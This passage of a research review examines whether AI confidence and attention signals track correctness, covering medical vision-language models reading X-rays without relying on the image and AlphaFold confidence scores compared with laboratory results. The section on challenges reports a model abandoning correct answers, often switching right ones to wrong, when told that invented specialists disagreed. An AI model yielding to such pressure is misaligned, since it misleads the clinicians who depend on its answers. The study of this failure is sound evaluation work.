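
MedGemma also used the abnormal region more than a doctor would have judged from its heat map. On the 474 PadChest images with results for every version, the radiologist's box contained 14.8% of the effect of hiding patches but only 8.7% of the attention.

A further test compared heat maps with radiologists' outlines on 643 cases from the CheXlocalize collection. None of the methods tested on the vision-language models produced heat maps with more than 22% of their weight inside the outlines. Two ordinary X-ray classifiers, trained only to name findings, served as controls. Their heat maps fell inside the outlines significantly more often than shuffled maps did. Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the failure is specific to the vision-language models' heat maps.

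The 22% ceiling only weakly supports that conclusion, because one of the classifiers that passed put only 21% of its weight inside the outlines. The best version of MedGemma put 21.4% inside, compared with about 15% for a shuffled map, so it also beat chance. The patch-hiding results are much stronger evidence against the heat maps.

### Evidence in favour of attention

An earlier study, *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), did find a link between attention and whether a model kept its answer when a question was rephrased. The study reworded 26,850 questions about chest X-rays without changing their meaning, for example by replacing "pneumothorax" with "collapsed lung". Between 3% and 37% of the rewordings reversed the answer, depending on the model and collection. On 200 PadChest images with boxes drawn by radiologists, the area inside the box received 14.2% of the attention when the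 answer stayed the same and 8.4% when it reversed.

Box size may explain part of this gap, since a large abnormality takes in more attention because of its area and is probably easier to recognise. A stable answer can also be wrong. MedGemma-27B flipped its answer on 9.4% of questions about whether a finding was present, about half the rate of the 4-billion-parameter model (18.2%). But it also gave the same answer 85% of the time when shown a grey square, compared with 66% for the smaller model, so some of its stability probably came from relying less on the image.

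Liu and colleagues went further and changed the attention. They first found that eight medical models attended to the relevant region less on medical images than on ordinary photographs. Then they modified one of the models, HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B, without retraining it:

1. They picked the 20 attention heads whose attention best matched the marked objects in ordinary photographs.
2. For each medical image, they averaged those heads' attention and marked the patches that received the least.
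3. At one layer, they blocked the question's tokens from taking in information from the marked patches.

Average accuracy on four sets of medical questions rose from 65.3% to 68.4%. Five clinicians compared heat maps for 20 cases without knowing which version had produced them, and preferred the modified model's maps 76% of the time.

The gain in accuracy is evidence that how a model attends to an image affects its answers. It is less clear that the gain came from attending more accurately to the relevant regions. Average accuracy was 68.2% whether the threshold for blocking patches was the 30th percentile of attention or the 90th, although the 90th blocks far more of the image. If precise location mattered, one would expect a bigger difference. Blocking the same number of random patches would be a good control.

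### Taking the image away

Models can often answer questions about medical images without seeing the images. *NeuroQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions about brain scans, cites a finding that leading models keep 70 to 99% of their accuracy on medical image questions when researchers remove the images. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), another benchmark, found that models without an image tend to choose "no pathology seen". That answer is right for every normal scan, which partly explains why models keep so much of their accuracy.

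*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, March 2026) compared the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose model, with two versions that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning, one on medical questions without images and one on questions with images. The table shows results for 100 questions from VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions. In the last two columns, the model saw a randomly chosen image from the same set.

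| | Accuracy, right image | Accuracy, grey square | Accuracy, random image | Answers that changed with a random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54% | 44% | 45% | 43% |
| Trained on text | 63% | 51% | 49% | 42% |
| Trained on images | 63% | 44% | 46% | 29% |

The two trained models were equally accurate but seem to have used the image differently. The text-trained model was still 51% accurate when a grey square replaced the image, so most of its score didn't require an image. The image-trained model lost more accuracy without the image, but it changed only 29% of its answers when the image changed. Zafar and colleagues treat both results as signs of poor grounding.

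The image-trained model may deserve more credit. When given a random image, it changed 29 answers and lost a net 17 correct ones, whereas the text-trained model changed 42 and lost a net 14. Many of the text-trained model's changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or a wrong answer with a right one. The image-trained model changed fewer answers, but its changes were more closely tied to correctness. The researchers also write that it gave about 60% of its answers across four question sets without using the image, because those answers stayed the same with a random one. Some of them should have stayed the same, since two images can have the same correct answer.

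These differences are also small for a sample of 100 questions. On PathVQA, a set of pathology questions, the text-trained model did better with random images (65%) than with the correct ones (56%), but the uncertainty range for the difference included zero. The 51% score is less impressive if many of the questions are yes-or-no, because guessing would get close to half of those right.

The measured effect of an image also depends on how it is removed. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, tested the same models on four question sets. The image-trained model averaged 58.8% with the right image, 46.3% with a grey square and 54.8% with no image. The right image therefore added 12.5 points compared with the grey square, but only four compared with no image. A grey square is an unusual input that may push a model towards particular answers,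 so those answers aren't necessarily the ones it would give from the question alone.

### Swaps with a known diagnosis

When a replacement image is chosen at random, it is unclear whether the answer should change. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) solved this by choosing replacements with known labels. They asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about findings on chest X-rays. For each correct answer, they replaced the image with another patient's X-ray that had the same label for that finding, and then with one that had the opposite label. A grounded model should keep its answer after the first swap and change it after the second.

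Four systems changed their right answers more often when the image was swapped for one with the opposite label (48 to 60%) than for one with the same label (18 to 26%). Mistral-Small-4 changed 15% after an opposite-label swap and 14% after a same-label swap, so its changes had almost nothing to do with the diagnosis. LLaVA-Med-7B answered "yes" to everything, which was always right on a set of 452 questions where every finding was present. On that set, a model that received only the question scored 92%, more than any of the multimodal systems that used the image.

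This test measures the model's accuracy on new patients, so it needs a labelled X-ray for every swap. Since the original answer was right, the model is right about the new patient if it keeps that answer after a same-label swap or changes it after an opposite-label swap. The rate of change after opposite-label swaps minus the rate after same-label swaps equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one on the replacement X-rays. A hospital can use the test to find out whether a model reads X-rays for a given finding, but not to tell which of today's answers are right.

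Lotfinia and colleagues also covered the region a radiologist had marked, which changed 18 to 34% of correct answers from the three multimodal systems that used the image. Covering an equal area elsewhere, usually the mirror position on the other side of the chest, changed 10 to 15%. The marked region therefore mattered, but most correct answers stayed the same when it was covered.

One of the eight systems was a simple classifier that receives only image features, so its answers have to come from the X-ray. It detected findings more accurately than the other seven, but covering the marked region changed only 6% of its correct answers. Signs of a disease may appear in several places, or the classifier may have used other clues, so an answer that stays the same when one region is covered doesn't mean that the system ignored the image.

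### Confidence and stability as signs of grounding

In the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, the systems were no more confident in right answers that depended on the marked region than in right answers that didn't, so confidence could not serve as an easier check of whether a right answer was grounded.

Users can also challenge an answer and see whether the model defends it. Felizzi, Causio and colleagues tried this in *Conviction Without Evidence* (October 2026) with 60 questions from the Italian medical licensing exam, all with images such as heart tracings, scans and skin photographs. A leading vision-language model answered each question once with its image and once with a white placeholder. The researchers then either asked the model whether it was sure or told it that three specialists agreed on a different answer.

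| Challenge | Changed answer, real image | Changed answer, blank image |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three invented specialists disagree | 94.4% | 98.1% |

Having the image didn't make the model less likely to change its answers. Under mild doubt, it changed them slightly more often with the image than without. The specialists got it to change its answer nearly every time, which left little room for a difference to show. But a second model that changed its answers less often gave a similar result, changing 34% with the image and 37% without. There were too few questions to rule out a modest difference.

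Even with the real image, the first model may have answered most questions from the text. In earlier runs, it answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly both with and without the image, and it needed the image to answer only four correctly. It abandoned all four of those answers when first challenged, but four is too few to conclude much.

The model's responses mentioned the blank image on 35 questions but still gave a confident answer on 29 of them. Challenging the model also made its answers worse. Among the 38 questions it had originally answered correctly, 99 of the 100 changes after ten rounds replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

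### Asking the model to point

Another approach is to make the model find the evidence, then answer from it. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Grounding Hurt Medical VQA?*, asked four leading models to draw a box around the relevant organ, cropped the image to that box, and asked the question again. Accuracy on closed questions fell for three of the four, including a drop from 80% to 71% for GPT-5.5.

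The models' boxes were inaccurate, but that doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. GPT-5.5, the best model, averaged 0.24 on the usual score, which is the area a box shares with the true box divided by the total area the two cover. When the researchers cropped the images to the correct boxes, accuracy still fell for every model, by 0.9 to 18 points compared with the full image. Chen and colleagues think the crop removes context, such as which side of the body an organ is on and what surrounds it. They haven't separated this from the effect of giving the model an unusually small image. Testing a crop of equal size around a random spot would help to do that.

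They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three ways. Training only on answers raised accuracy on closed questions from 65% to 77% on SLAKE, the set with boxes, but the model then produced no usable boxes in 418 attempts. Adding examples with shuffled boxes made it draw boxes again, but their overlap with the true boxes was only 0.02. When examples with true boxes made up about 15% of the training set, overlap rose to 0.36 on images the model hadn't trained on, and accuracy on closed questions was 78%. A model can therefore learn to locate organs without losing accuracy. But this model answered from the full image and drew its boxes in response to separate requests, so a good box doesn't show that the answer came from that region.

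Zafar and colleagues tried to train for grounding more directly. For each training question, they found a very similar image with a different right answer. The model earned one point for a correct answer and half a point if its answer changed when they substituted the similar image. Average accuracy over four question sets rose from 56.5% to 63.3%, though some of the training material came from the same sets. The share of questions the model got wrong with the real image but right with a scrambled one fell from 14% to 6%.

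Grounding got worse by another measure. When the researchers scrambled the patches of an image, the trained model gave the same answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the original model. Training had rewarded sensitivity to a different kind of change.

### The chest-drain confounder

A probe can also depend on the image for the wrong reason. In *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Kale and Bajwa (2026) asked several models whether X-rays showed a pneumothorax. They used 432 X-rays with the condition and 432 without, from the public ChestX-ray14 collection. Two models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, answered "no" every time, often with a fluent description of the signs they had supposedly ruled out.

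The researchers then trained a linear probe for pneumothorax on each model's last-layer hidden state at the point where it answers. The table shows the share of pneumothoraces each model reported, followed by AUROCs.

| Model | Reported | YES-or-NO margin | Probe, all patients | Probe, positives without drains | Probe, SIIM-ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 38% | 0.795 | 0.819 | 0.631 | 0.891 |
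| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.598 | 0.851 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 0% | 0.641 | 0.613 | 0.411 | 0.746 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0.586 | 0.545 | 0.421 | 0.716 |

Doctors treat many pneumothoraces by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. The tube is visible on later X-rays, and many of the positive X-rays in ChestX-ray14 were taken after treatment. A probe that detects the tube will therefore score well even if it can't recognise a collapsed lung. It will be least useful for untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

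When Kale and Bajwa kept only the positive patients without drains, the probe's AUROC for Lingshu fell from 0.786 to 0.598. The overall AUROC is roughly the average for positive patients with and without drains, weighted by each group's share. MedGemma reported a drain in 54% of a sample of positive X-rays. If that share is right, and the probe and the comparison patients stayed the same, the probe must have scored about 0.95 on patients with drains, whom doctors had already treated.

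The drop may exaggerate the drain's effect. Doctors often leave small pneumothoraces to heal without a drain, so the remaining cases were probably harder. The group was also small (92 X-rays), and a model had labelled which ones showed drains. In another check, the researchers removed from the hidden states the direction that best predicted a drain, and no probe's AUROC changed by more than 0.067. This suggests a smaller role for the drain, although other directions may have carried information about it.

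The drain-free group was too small and its labels too uncertain to settle the question, so Kale and Bajwa repeated the procedure on a second dataset, SIIM-ACR. Software had extracted the first dataset's diagnoses from written reports, and a patient whose lung had re-expanded after treatment could still count as positive. In SIIM-ACR, radiologists had outlined each pneumothorax on the image. Lingshu's probe reached 0.851 there. Kale and Bajwa call this the decisive test because an outlined pneumothorax can't be a leftover label from a treated patient.

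The outlines confirm that a patient has a pneumothorax, but the same patient can also have a drain, so the probe may still be detecting drains in some of the patients included in the 0.851 result. Kina and Petersen (2026) studied this shortcut in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, using SIIM-ACR images that other researchers had labelled for drains.

Kina and Petersen also showed how misleading the drain can be. They selected X-rays from another collection, CheXpert, so that drains and pneumothorax usually occurred together, and trained an ordinary classifier on them. Its AUROC was 0.995 on test patients who fitted this pattern and 0.23 on those who didn't. An AUROC of 0.23 here means the classifier usually ranked treated patients without a pneumothorax above untreated patients with one. Recalibrating the scores separately for patients with and without drains brought both figures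 to 0.73. So the classifier had also learned something about the disease, but the correction works only if someone records which patients have drains.

The probe results are also a weaker case for looking inside the model than they seem. Kale and Bajwa conclude that the two failing models represent pneumothorax internally but suppress it in their answers. On ChestX-ray14, however, the YES-or-NO margin ranked patients slightly better than the probe for both of these models and for Lingshu. The verdict there was more miscalibrated than concealed, in the terms of the logic experiments, and for Qwen it was weak by either measure. On SIIM-ACR, the probes for the failing models did better, at 0.746 and 0.716. Testing them only on patients without drains would show how much of that performance comes from the disease, and comparing them with the margin on the same X-rays would show how much of it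 a user could get without the hidden states.

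## Proteins: prediction confidence against laboratory results

A laboratory can make a newly designed protein and measure whether it folds and binds to its target, so checking a design doesn't depend on experts who may disagree, as reading an X-ray does. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional structure, gives confidence scores with every prediction. Researchers widely use these scores to judge whether a predicted structure is accurate, which is what DeepMind trained them for. They also use the scores to choose which newly designed proteins to make, but the scores are much less reliable for that purpose.

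### How AlphaFold predicts its own errors

A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, that folds into a particular shape. Structural biologists often measure the accuracy of a predicted shape with the local distance difference test (LDDT). They take the pairs of atoms that lie close together in the experimental structure and check whether each pair is about the same distance apart in the prediction. The score is the share of pairs that pass, averaged over tolerances of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and two bonded carbon atoms are about 1.5 Å apart.

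AlphaFold's best-known confidence score, pLDDT, is a prediction of this measure. *Characterizing the fragmentation of AlphaFold predictions* (Cazals and Sarti, 2026) describes how AlphaFold 2 produces it. The network holds a vector of 384 numbers for each residue, and a component called the confidence head turns that vector into a score. During training, DeepMind had the experimental structure of each protein, so it could calculate the true LDDT and fit the head to predict it. For a new protein with no experimental structure, the head estimates what the LDDT would be. Scores usually run from 0 to 100, where above 90 means very high confidence and below 50 means very low confidence.

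The confidence head resembles a probe, except that DeepMind trained it with the rest of the network instead of fitting it afterwards. Its labels are also laboratory measurements, which few of the probes for medical answers had. Although pLDDT is an internal signal, people can use it without AlphaFold's weights because the program writes it into every structure file.

pLDDT covers only a residue's immediate surroundings. Two parts of a protein can each have the right shape and still sit at the wrong angle to each other, so AlphaFold also predicts a quantity called the aligned error. Dunbrack (2025), in *Rēs ipSAE loquunt*, explains the calculation. Lay the predicted structure over the true one so that residue *i* coincides in both. The aligned error of residue *j* is then its distance from its true position. AlphaFold estimates a probability for each of 64 ranges of this distance, and the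 average over those ranges is the predicted aligned error, PAEᵢⱼ.

When two proteins bind, AlphaFold condenses these errors into one score for the fit between them, called ipTM. In a slightly simplified form,

ipTM = maxᵢ meanⱼ 1 / (1 + (PAEᵢⱼ / *d*₀)²),

where *i* is a residue of one protein, *j* runs over all the residues of the other, and *d*₀ is a distance that grows with the size of the proteins. For 500 residues, *d*₀ is about 8 Å, so an error of 2 Å contributes 0.94 to the mean and an error of 24 Å contributes 0.10.

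The mean includes every residue of the other protein, even disordered stretches that have no fixed position and play no part in the binding. Dunbrack shows the effect with KRAS, a protein often mutated in cancer, and the piece of RAF1 that binds it. The ipTM is 0.9 when only the folded parts are included. Adding 120 disordered residues to each protein lowers it to 0.59, although the predicted contact between the proteins stays the same.

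Dunbrack's replacement, ipSAE, counts only pairs whose PAE is below a cutoff and shrinks *d*₀ to match the number of residues that remain. That brings the score for KRAS and RAF1 back to 0.8. The smaller *d*₀ matters because a few pairs in unrelated proteins will have a low PAE by chance. For RAF1 and RIPK1, which aren't known to bind, the cutoff alone gave a misleading score of 0.46, and shrinking *d*₀ as well reduced it to 0.04.

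### Confidence and the accuracy of a structure

DeepMind tested pLDDT on 10,215 protein chains kept out of training, and reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021) that the score was well calibrated. Its correlation with the true LDDT was about 0.76.

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, made a more demanding comparison, between AlphaFold's predictions and 102 electron density maps. Crystallographers direct X-rays at a protein crystal, calculate a map of where its electrons are, and fit a model of the atoms into the map. The researchers calculated the 102 maps with help from AlphaFold but without the published models, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. Even so, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the maps, against 0.86 for the published models.

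The table shows how far the predicted residues were from their positions in the published models. For comparison, the last row shows how far apart the same residues are when crystallographers determine a protein's structure in two different crystal forms.

| pLDDT | Share of residues | Median error | Off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 86% | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 10% | 1.1 Å | 22% |
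| 70 to 80 | 2% | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 2% | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Two crystal forms | | 0.3 Å | 5% |

pLDDT was clearly informative, since large errors were nearly eight times as common in the lowest band as in the highest. But so many residues were in the highest band that it contained about two-thirds of all the large errors. A biologist who checked only the low-confidence parts of these proteins would have missed most of the mistakes. (These were unusually predictable proteins. In AlphaFold's predictions for all human proteins, only 36% of residues score above 90.)

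pLDDT was never meant to predict some of these errors. Terwilliger and colleagues laid each predicted chain over the whole experimental chain, so if one part of the protein pointed the wrong way, every residue in that part counted as an error. When they smoothly bent the predictions to follow the experimental structures, the median deviation fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å. PAE is the score that should reveal such distortions.

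Other errors were local, in the side chain of a residue, the group of atoms that sticks out from the backbone and often touches other molecules. Among residues with a pLDDT of at least 70, 7% of side chains clearly contradicted the density map, compared with 2% between two crystal forms. The rate was also 7% for the residues that the original publications had discussed by name, which are often the ones that matter in drug design.

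Some predicted structures can be doubted without a crystal structure to compare them with. In *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) found helices of 100 to 300 residues with sharp bends, and implausible spiral stacks called beta solenoids, in AlphaFold's public database. Many have a pLDDT above 70. They built a second score from the number of neighbours around each residue, and it is low for hallucinated helices with high pLDDT. This score is an output-side signal because it needs only the finished structure.

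### From the pose of a drug to whether it binds

A ligand is a molecule, such as a drug, that attaches to a protein, and its position when attached is its pose. AlphaFold 3, Boltz-2 and Chai-1 predict the structures of a protein and its ligand together, which researchers call co-folding. A team developing drugs against the macrodomain, part of a SARS-CoV-2 protein, tested all three models on 551 ligands whose X-ray structures it had not yet published. Of these ligands, 489 had structures clear enough to use.

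AlphaFold 3 placed roughly 70% of the ligands within 2 Å of their true positions. DOCK3.7, a conventional docking program that fits molecules into a fixed pocket using an approximate energy, placed 40%. For all three co-folding models, confidence in a predicted pose separated good poses from bad ones with an AUROC of about 0.75, compared with 0.67 for the docking energy. The models' confidence worked about as well for ligands unlike any in the training data, although the models may have trained on up to 326 other structures of the same protein.

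The team then tested how well each score could predict whether a molecule binds at all. In three earlier projects, chemists had used docking to search hundreds of millions of molecules or more, then tested several hundred promising ones in the laboratory. The last three columns of the table give AUROCs for how well each score separated true ligands from false hits.

| Target | Molecules tested | True ligands | Docking energy | AlphaFold 3 confidence | Boltz-2 predicted affinity |
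|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ2 receptor | 506 | 201 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 1,293 | 247 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 541 | 205 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.71 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence score did worse than docking on all three targets, and on the dopamine receptor it was slightly worse than guessing. Docking is also about 10,000 times faster, so there was no reason to prefer AlphaFold's score on these targets.

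The most likely explanation is what AlphaFold 3 was trained to predict. It learned to predict position errors from complexes that exist, so it never had to learn which complexes would fail to form. Boltz-2 has a separate part that predicts affinity, or binding strength, and it did better than AlphaFold's confidence on every target. That affinity score was almost useless for judging poses (an AUROC of 0.54 on the macrodomain), while Boltz-2's ordinary confidence score reached 0.75, so the two scores are useful for different tasks and can't simply be swapped.

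Confidence also predicted binding strength poorly. For AlphaFold 3, the correlation between confidence and measured potency was 0.31 among the macrodomain ligands, 0.18 among the true σ2 ligands, and slightly negative for the dopamine receptor. *Discovery of Covalent Ligands with AlphaFold3* used an AlphaFold 3 error score to find molecules that bond permanently to their targets. The score showed no apparent correlation with affinity but was still useful for coarse sorting.

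### Binding sites that can no longer bind

Ordinary test sets can't show whether a co-folding model has learned the physics of binding or only which pockets usually hold which ligands. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, separated these by damaging the pockets. One of their examples was CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They changed the 11 residues that touch ATP in three ways:

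1. They replaced all 11 with glycine, the smallest residue, which removes the side chains that hold ATP in place.
2. They replaced all 11 with phenylalanine, which fills the pocket with bulky, greasy rings.
3. They replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity.

All four models tested put ATP in essentially its usual place after the glycine change. Even when phenylalanine filled the pocket, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom still placed ATP entirely inside it, and some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms.

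To check whether ATP should stay bound, Masters and colleagues ran physics simulations of it moving in and out of each pocket. ATP was bound 61% of the time in the normal pocket and 42% in the glycine version, so leaving it in place after the glycine change may not be much of a mistake. It was never bound in the other two versions, so leaving it in place there does count against the models.

They then damaged the pockets of 285 known complexes and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. More than half of the poses it had originally predicted correctly stayed the same after each kind of damage. Confidence scores didn't help much in spotting these cases. Among complexes scoring above 80, between 42% and 52% kept the original pose, compared with 78% when the pocket was intact.

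The models' inputs may explain this. Most co-folding models search for related proteins and use their sequences and structures as input. Changing a few residues in the pocket hardly affects the search results, so much of the input stays the same. This is a failure of grounding, like that of the vision-language models that answered mostly from the question rather than the X-ray. Something similar can happen with real drugs. Zovegalisib binds to an unusual pocket in a cancer-related protein, but in *Benchmarking Protein–Ligand Cofolding Models* (2026), every model placed it in the familiar ATP pocket, about 16 Å away.

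### Which designed proteins will fold?

Protein designers create sequences that have no natural relatives, often with specialised software, and then run a structure predictor on them. If the predictor's confidence is high, they test the design in the laboratory. When software wrote the sequence, the predictor is scoring another program's work, like the second language model that scored diagnoses by their perplexity.

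Garcia, Dixit and Rocklin (2026), in *Evaluating zero‐shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, collected 614 designs from 11 earlier studies. A design counted as a success if bacteria produced it and it dissolved, stayed as single molecules, and had the intended mix of helices and strands. The original designers had used Rosetta, which relies on approximate physical energies, so nobody had already selected the designs for high pLDDT.

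The researchers set aside 44 designs with published structures and compared several scores on the other 570. AUROCs ranged from 0.60 for AlphaFold 3's pLDDT to 0.72 for the pLDDT of ESMFold, a predictor based on a language model trained on protein sequences. Combining all the scores also gave 0.72, so the other scores added almost nothing to ESMFold's pLDDT.

A score this weak can still save money. Keeping the half of the designs with the highest pLDDT raised the success rate from 39% to 57%. By the same figures, about 22% of the other half would also have worked, so the filter discarded more than a quarter of the successful designs. A perfect score would have raised the success rate in the kept half to 79%.

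Most failures had little to do with the shape of a single chain, which is what these models predict. Of the 345 failed designs, about 65% were insoluble or clumped together, and another 16% failed because the bacteria produced too little protein. Only 59 were soluble single molecules with the wrong structure, and some of those had high-confidence AlphaFold predictions.

No single cutoff worked for every kind of fold. Success rates ranged from 21% for one set of barrel-shaped proteins to 88% for a set of curved sheets, and typical pLDDT also differed from fold to fold. Failed designs with easily predicted folds often scored higher than successful designs with folds that are hard to predict. A laboratory that applied one cutoff to every fold would therefore reject good designs with hard-to-predict folds. Within individual studies, which mostly covered a few related folds, the average AUROC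 was between 0.63 and 0.71, so the scores are reasonable for ranking designs of the same type.

### Ranking designed binders

A binder is a protein designed to attach to a particular target, such as a receptor on a cancer cell. A laboratory usually tests only the top of a ranked list, so researchers often score a ranking by its average precision. To calculate it, go down the list and stop at each design that really binds. At each stop, note the share of designs so far that bind, then average those shares. If there are *R* binders and the *k*th of them is at rank *r*ₖ,

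average precision = (1/*R*) Σ *k* / *r*ₖ.

Suppose three of ten designs bind, and they are at ranks 1, 3 and 6. The shares of binders among the designs up to those ranks are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, so the average precision is their mean, 0.72. A perfect ranking gets 1. In a long list, a random ordering gets about the same value as the hit rate, the share of designs that bind. In a short list, it gets a higher value on average. For these ten designs, random orderings would average 0.45, compared with a hit rate of 0.30. An average precision therefore means little unless the chance level is also reported.

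The largest comparison of scores for binders is *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*, a meta-analysis of 3,766 laboratory-tested designs against 15 targets. In it, ipSAE from AlphaFold 3 had 1.4 times the average precision of ipAE, an older score that averages the PAE between the two proteins. Adding physical descriptions of the contact surface, such as how well the two shapes fit together, improved the predictions further. Performance differed between targets, but simple linear models with a few AlphaFold 3 scores worked well across datasets and transferred more easily than most of the probes on language models.

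Anthropic used much of this dataset to prepare its own test, described in *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026). The subset had 3,532 designs against 13 targets, and 391 of the designs bound. AlphaFold 3's ipSAE had an average precision of 0.55. Averaging the ipSAE of three newer predictors (ESMFold2, a faster version of it, and Protenix v2) raised this to 0.66, although the uncertainty range for the improvement was wide, from 0.02 to 0.26.

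Two Claude models then designed binders without human help on any design decision. They chose where on each target to bind, ran open-source design programs, filtered the candidates largely with the combined ipSAE score, and delivered 30 ranked designs per target in each campaign. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs without knowing their ranks. Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 bound, a hit rate of 27%.

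The score was informative within a target. Recalculated under uniform settings, it had a mean average precision of 0.52 over the 13 targets with enough binders and non-binders to judge. Shanehsazzadeh gives the chance level as 0.31, the mean hit rate, but it is slightly higher for lists of this length. For example, random orderings of 90 designs with 28 binders would average 0.34. Claude could also take account of variety and risk in its own rankings, which reached 0.48, so its judgement added nothing measurable to the score. Its rankings were still useful for deciding what to test, because 49% of its top-ranked designs bound, compared with 28% of all the designs in the same lists.

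The score poorly predicted which targets the designs would fail to bind. None of the 90 designs against MBP, a bacterial protein, bound. Only three of 90 bound BBF-14, an artificial protein, and only one of 30 bound the enzyme 15-PGDH. The median scores for these three targets were between 0.68 and 0.70, close to the median of 0.72 for VEGF-A, a growth factor that 54 of 90 designs bound. Low scores didn't reliably indicate failure either. Many designs against latent GDF-8 scored near zero on the recalculated scale because the predictors couldn't model the target properly, yet 14 of 60 bound.

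Among the designs that bound, higher scores were only weakly associated with stronger binding (a rank correlation of 0.16, or 0.25 within targets). Confidence was also a weak predictor of potency in the small-molecule results.

Laboratories can disagree about the same design. One laboratory fixed the designs to a sensor and washed the target over them, while the other first attached the designs to part of an antibody. Their initial verdicts agreed for 89% of the designs that both measured, with a kappa of 0.71. That is far better agreement than in most of the physicians' ratings of medical answers.

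### Why a score looks worse after selection

The 0.52 probably understates how well the score can predict binding, because Claude had already used the score to discard weaker candidates. Statisticians call this range restriction. If every design tested in the laboratory has a high score, the scores differ little, and other influences on binding outweigh those differences.

The size of the effect is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose the score and the outcome have a correlation of *r* among all candidates, and selection cuts the standard deviation of the scores to a fraction *u* of its original value. If the relation is linear with a constant spread, the correlation among the selected candidates is

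*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

If normally distributed scores have a correlation of 0.6 with laboratory results, keeping only the top tenth of scores reduces their standard deviation to 41% of its original value and the correlation to 0.29. A researcher who saw only the selected designs would conclude that the score was a weak predictor, although its correlation across the full set is still 0.6.

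Range restriction affects only how well the score appears to work when researchers evaluate it on the selected designs, so it is separate from the tendency of top-scoring designs to be worse than their scores suggest.

Anthropic's data show signs of this selection effect. On the meta-analysis designs, 11% of which bound, the combined score reached an average precision of 0.66. On Claude's designs, about 31% of which bound, it reached 0.52, a much smaller gain over chance. Selection can't fully explain the difference, because the targets were also different and Anthropic had chosen the combination partly for its performance on the meta-analysis data.

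Shanehsazzadeh also rescored Claude's designs with seven predictors that were not used in the ranking score. Together they reached 0.57, better than the three predictors that were used. Range restriction would produce such a gap, because selection narrows the scores of the predictors it uses more than the scores of the others. But the same gap would appear if Claude's optimisation had found designs that the three predictors score too highly. Seven predictors may also be more accurate than three. Making and testing a random sample of the rejected designs would help distinguish these explanations, because it would show how often low-scoring designs bind.

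Another solution is to use designs that nobody has filtered with the score. Liu, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this in *ProtDBench*, using an older collection of binder designs made with physical energy calculations and tested without AlphaFold filtering. They took the top 1% of designs ranked by each of several predictors. No predictor was best for every target, and different predictors found largely different true binders. Requiring several predictors to agree would have discarded most of the binders that at least one had found. The 1% cutoff exaggerates the disagreement, because two rankings can be similar overall but share few of their top entries. Still, pooling the predictors' choices found substantially more binders for several targets.

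Selection also complicates the comparison between AlphaFold 3 and docking. Most of the molecules in the three screens had been chosen by docking, which the macrodomain team thought gave docking an advantage. But range restriction should have made docking look worse. The chemists had deliberately tested some molecules with mediocre and poor docking scores, which kept the range wider than usual, so it is hard to say which effect was larger.

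### Designs optimised for confidence

Some design programs not only select sequences for confidence but also change them to increase it. BindCraft uses AlphaFold 2's gradients to repeatedly adjust a binder's amino acids and improve the model's scores. *Sequence and structural determinants of efficacious de novo chimaeric antigen receptors* describes using BindCraft to design binders for a cancer target and then ranking them by ipTM, so AlphaFold 2 both guided the design and scored the result. The method resembles training a language model on its own confidence, except that it updates the sequence instead of the model.

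Optimisation may find sequences that AlphaFold overrates. Garcia and colleagues cite several studies in which designed proteins had very high confidence scores but failed to express or fold. Anthropic's campaigns give more direct evidence, because 135 of the tested designs came from FreeBindCraft, an open version of BindCraft. The seven main design programs, including FreeBindCraft, each had a hit rate between 22% and 43%. Most of FreeBindCraft's designs therefore failed, but programs that work differently had hit rates in the same range. Claude had filtered the designs with newer predictors, which may have removed some that only AlphaFold 2 overrated.

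None of the 90 designs against MBP bound, although they scored nearly as well as successful designs for other targets and a known MBP binder worked in the same test. Claude had put most of its designs, across all targets, through at least one round of computer optimisation before choosing which to deliver. This procedure succeeded on most other targets, so optimisation alone can't explain the MBP failure. A better test of optimisation's effect would compare designs for the same target that have equal scores but went through different amounts of optimisation. If the heavily optimised ones bound less often, that would be good evidence that optimisation weakens the link between score and binding. Anthropic has released each design's history, so other researchers may be able to run this comparison.

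Designs can also score well and fail even when no one has optimised them for the score. In *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*, Carcelén, Peñas-Utrilla and colleagues (2026) used Rosetta to design 22 proteins to bind the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein. None showed measurable binding, although AlphaFold 2 predicted that they would fold as planned, with a mean pLDDT between 90 and 93, about the same as for ten binders known to work.

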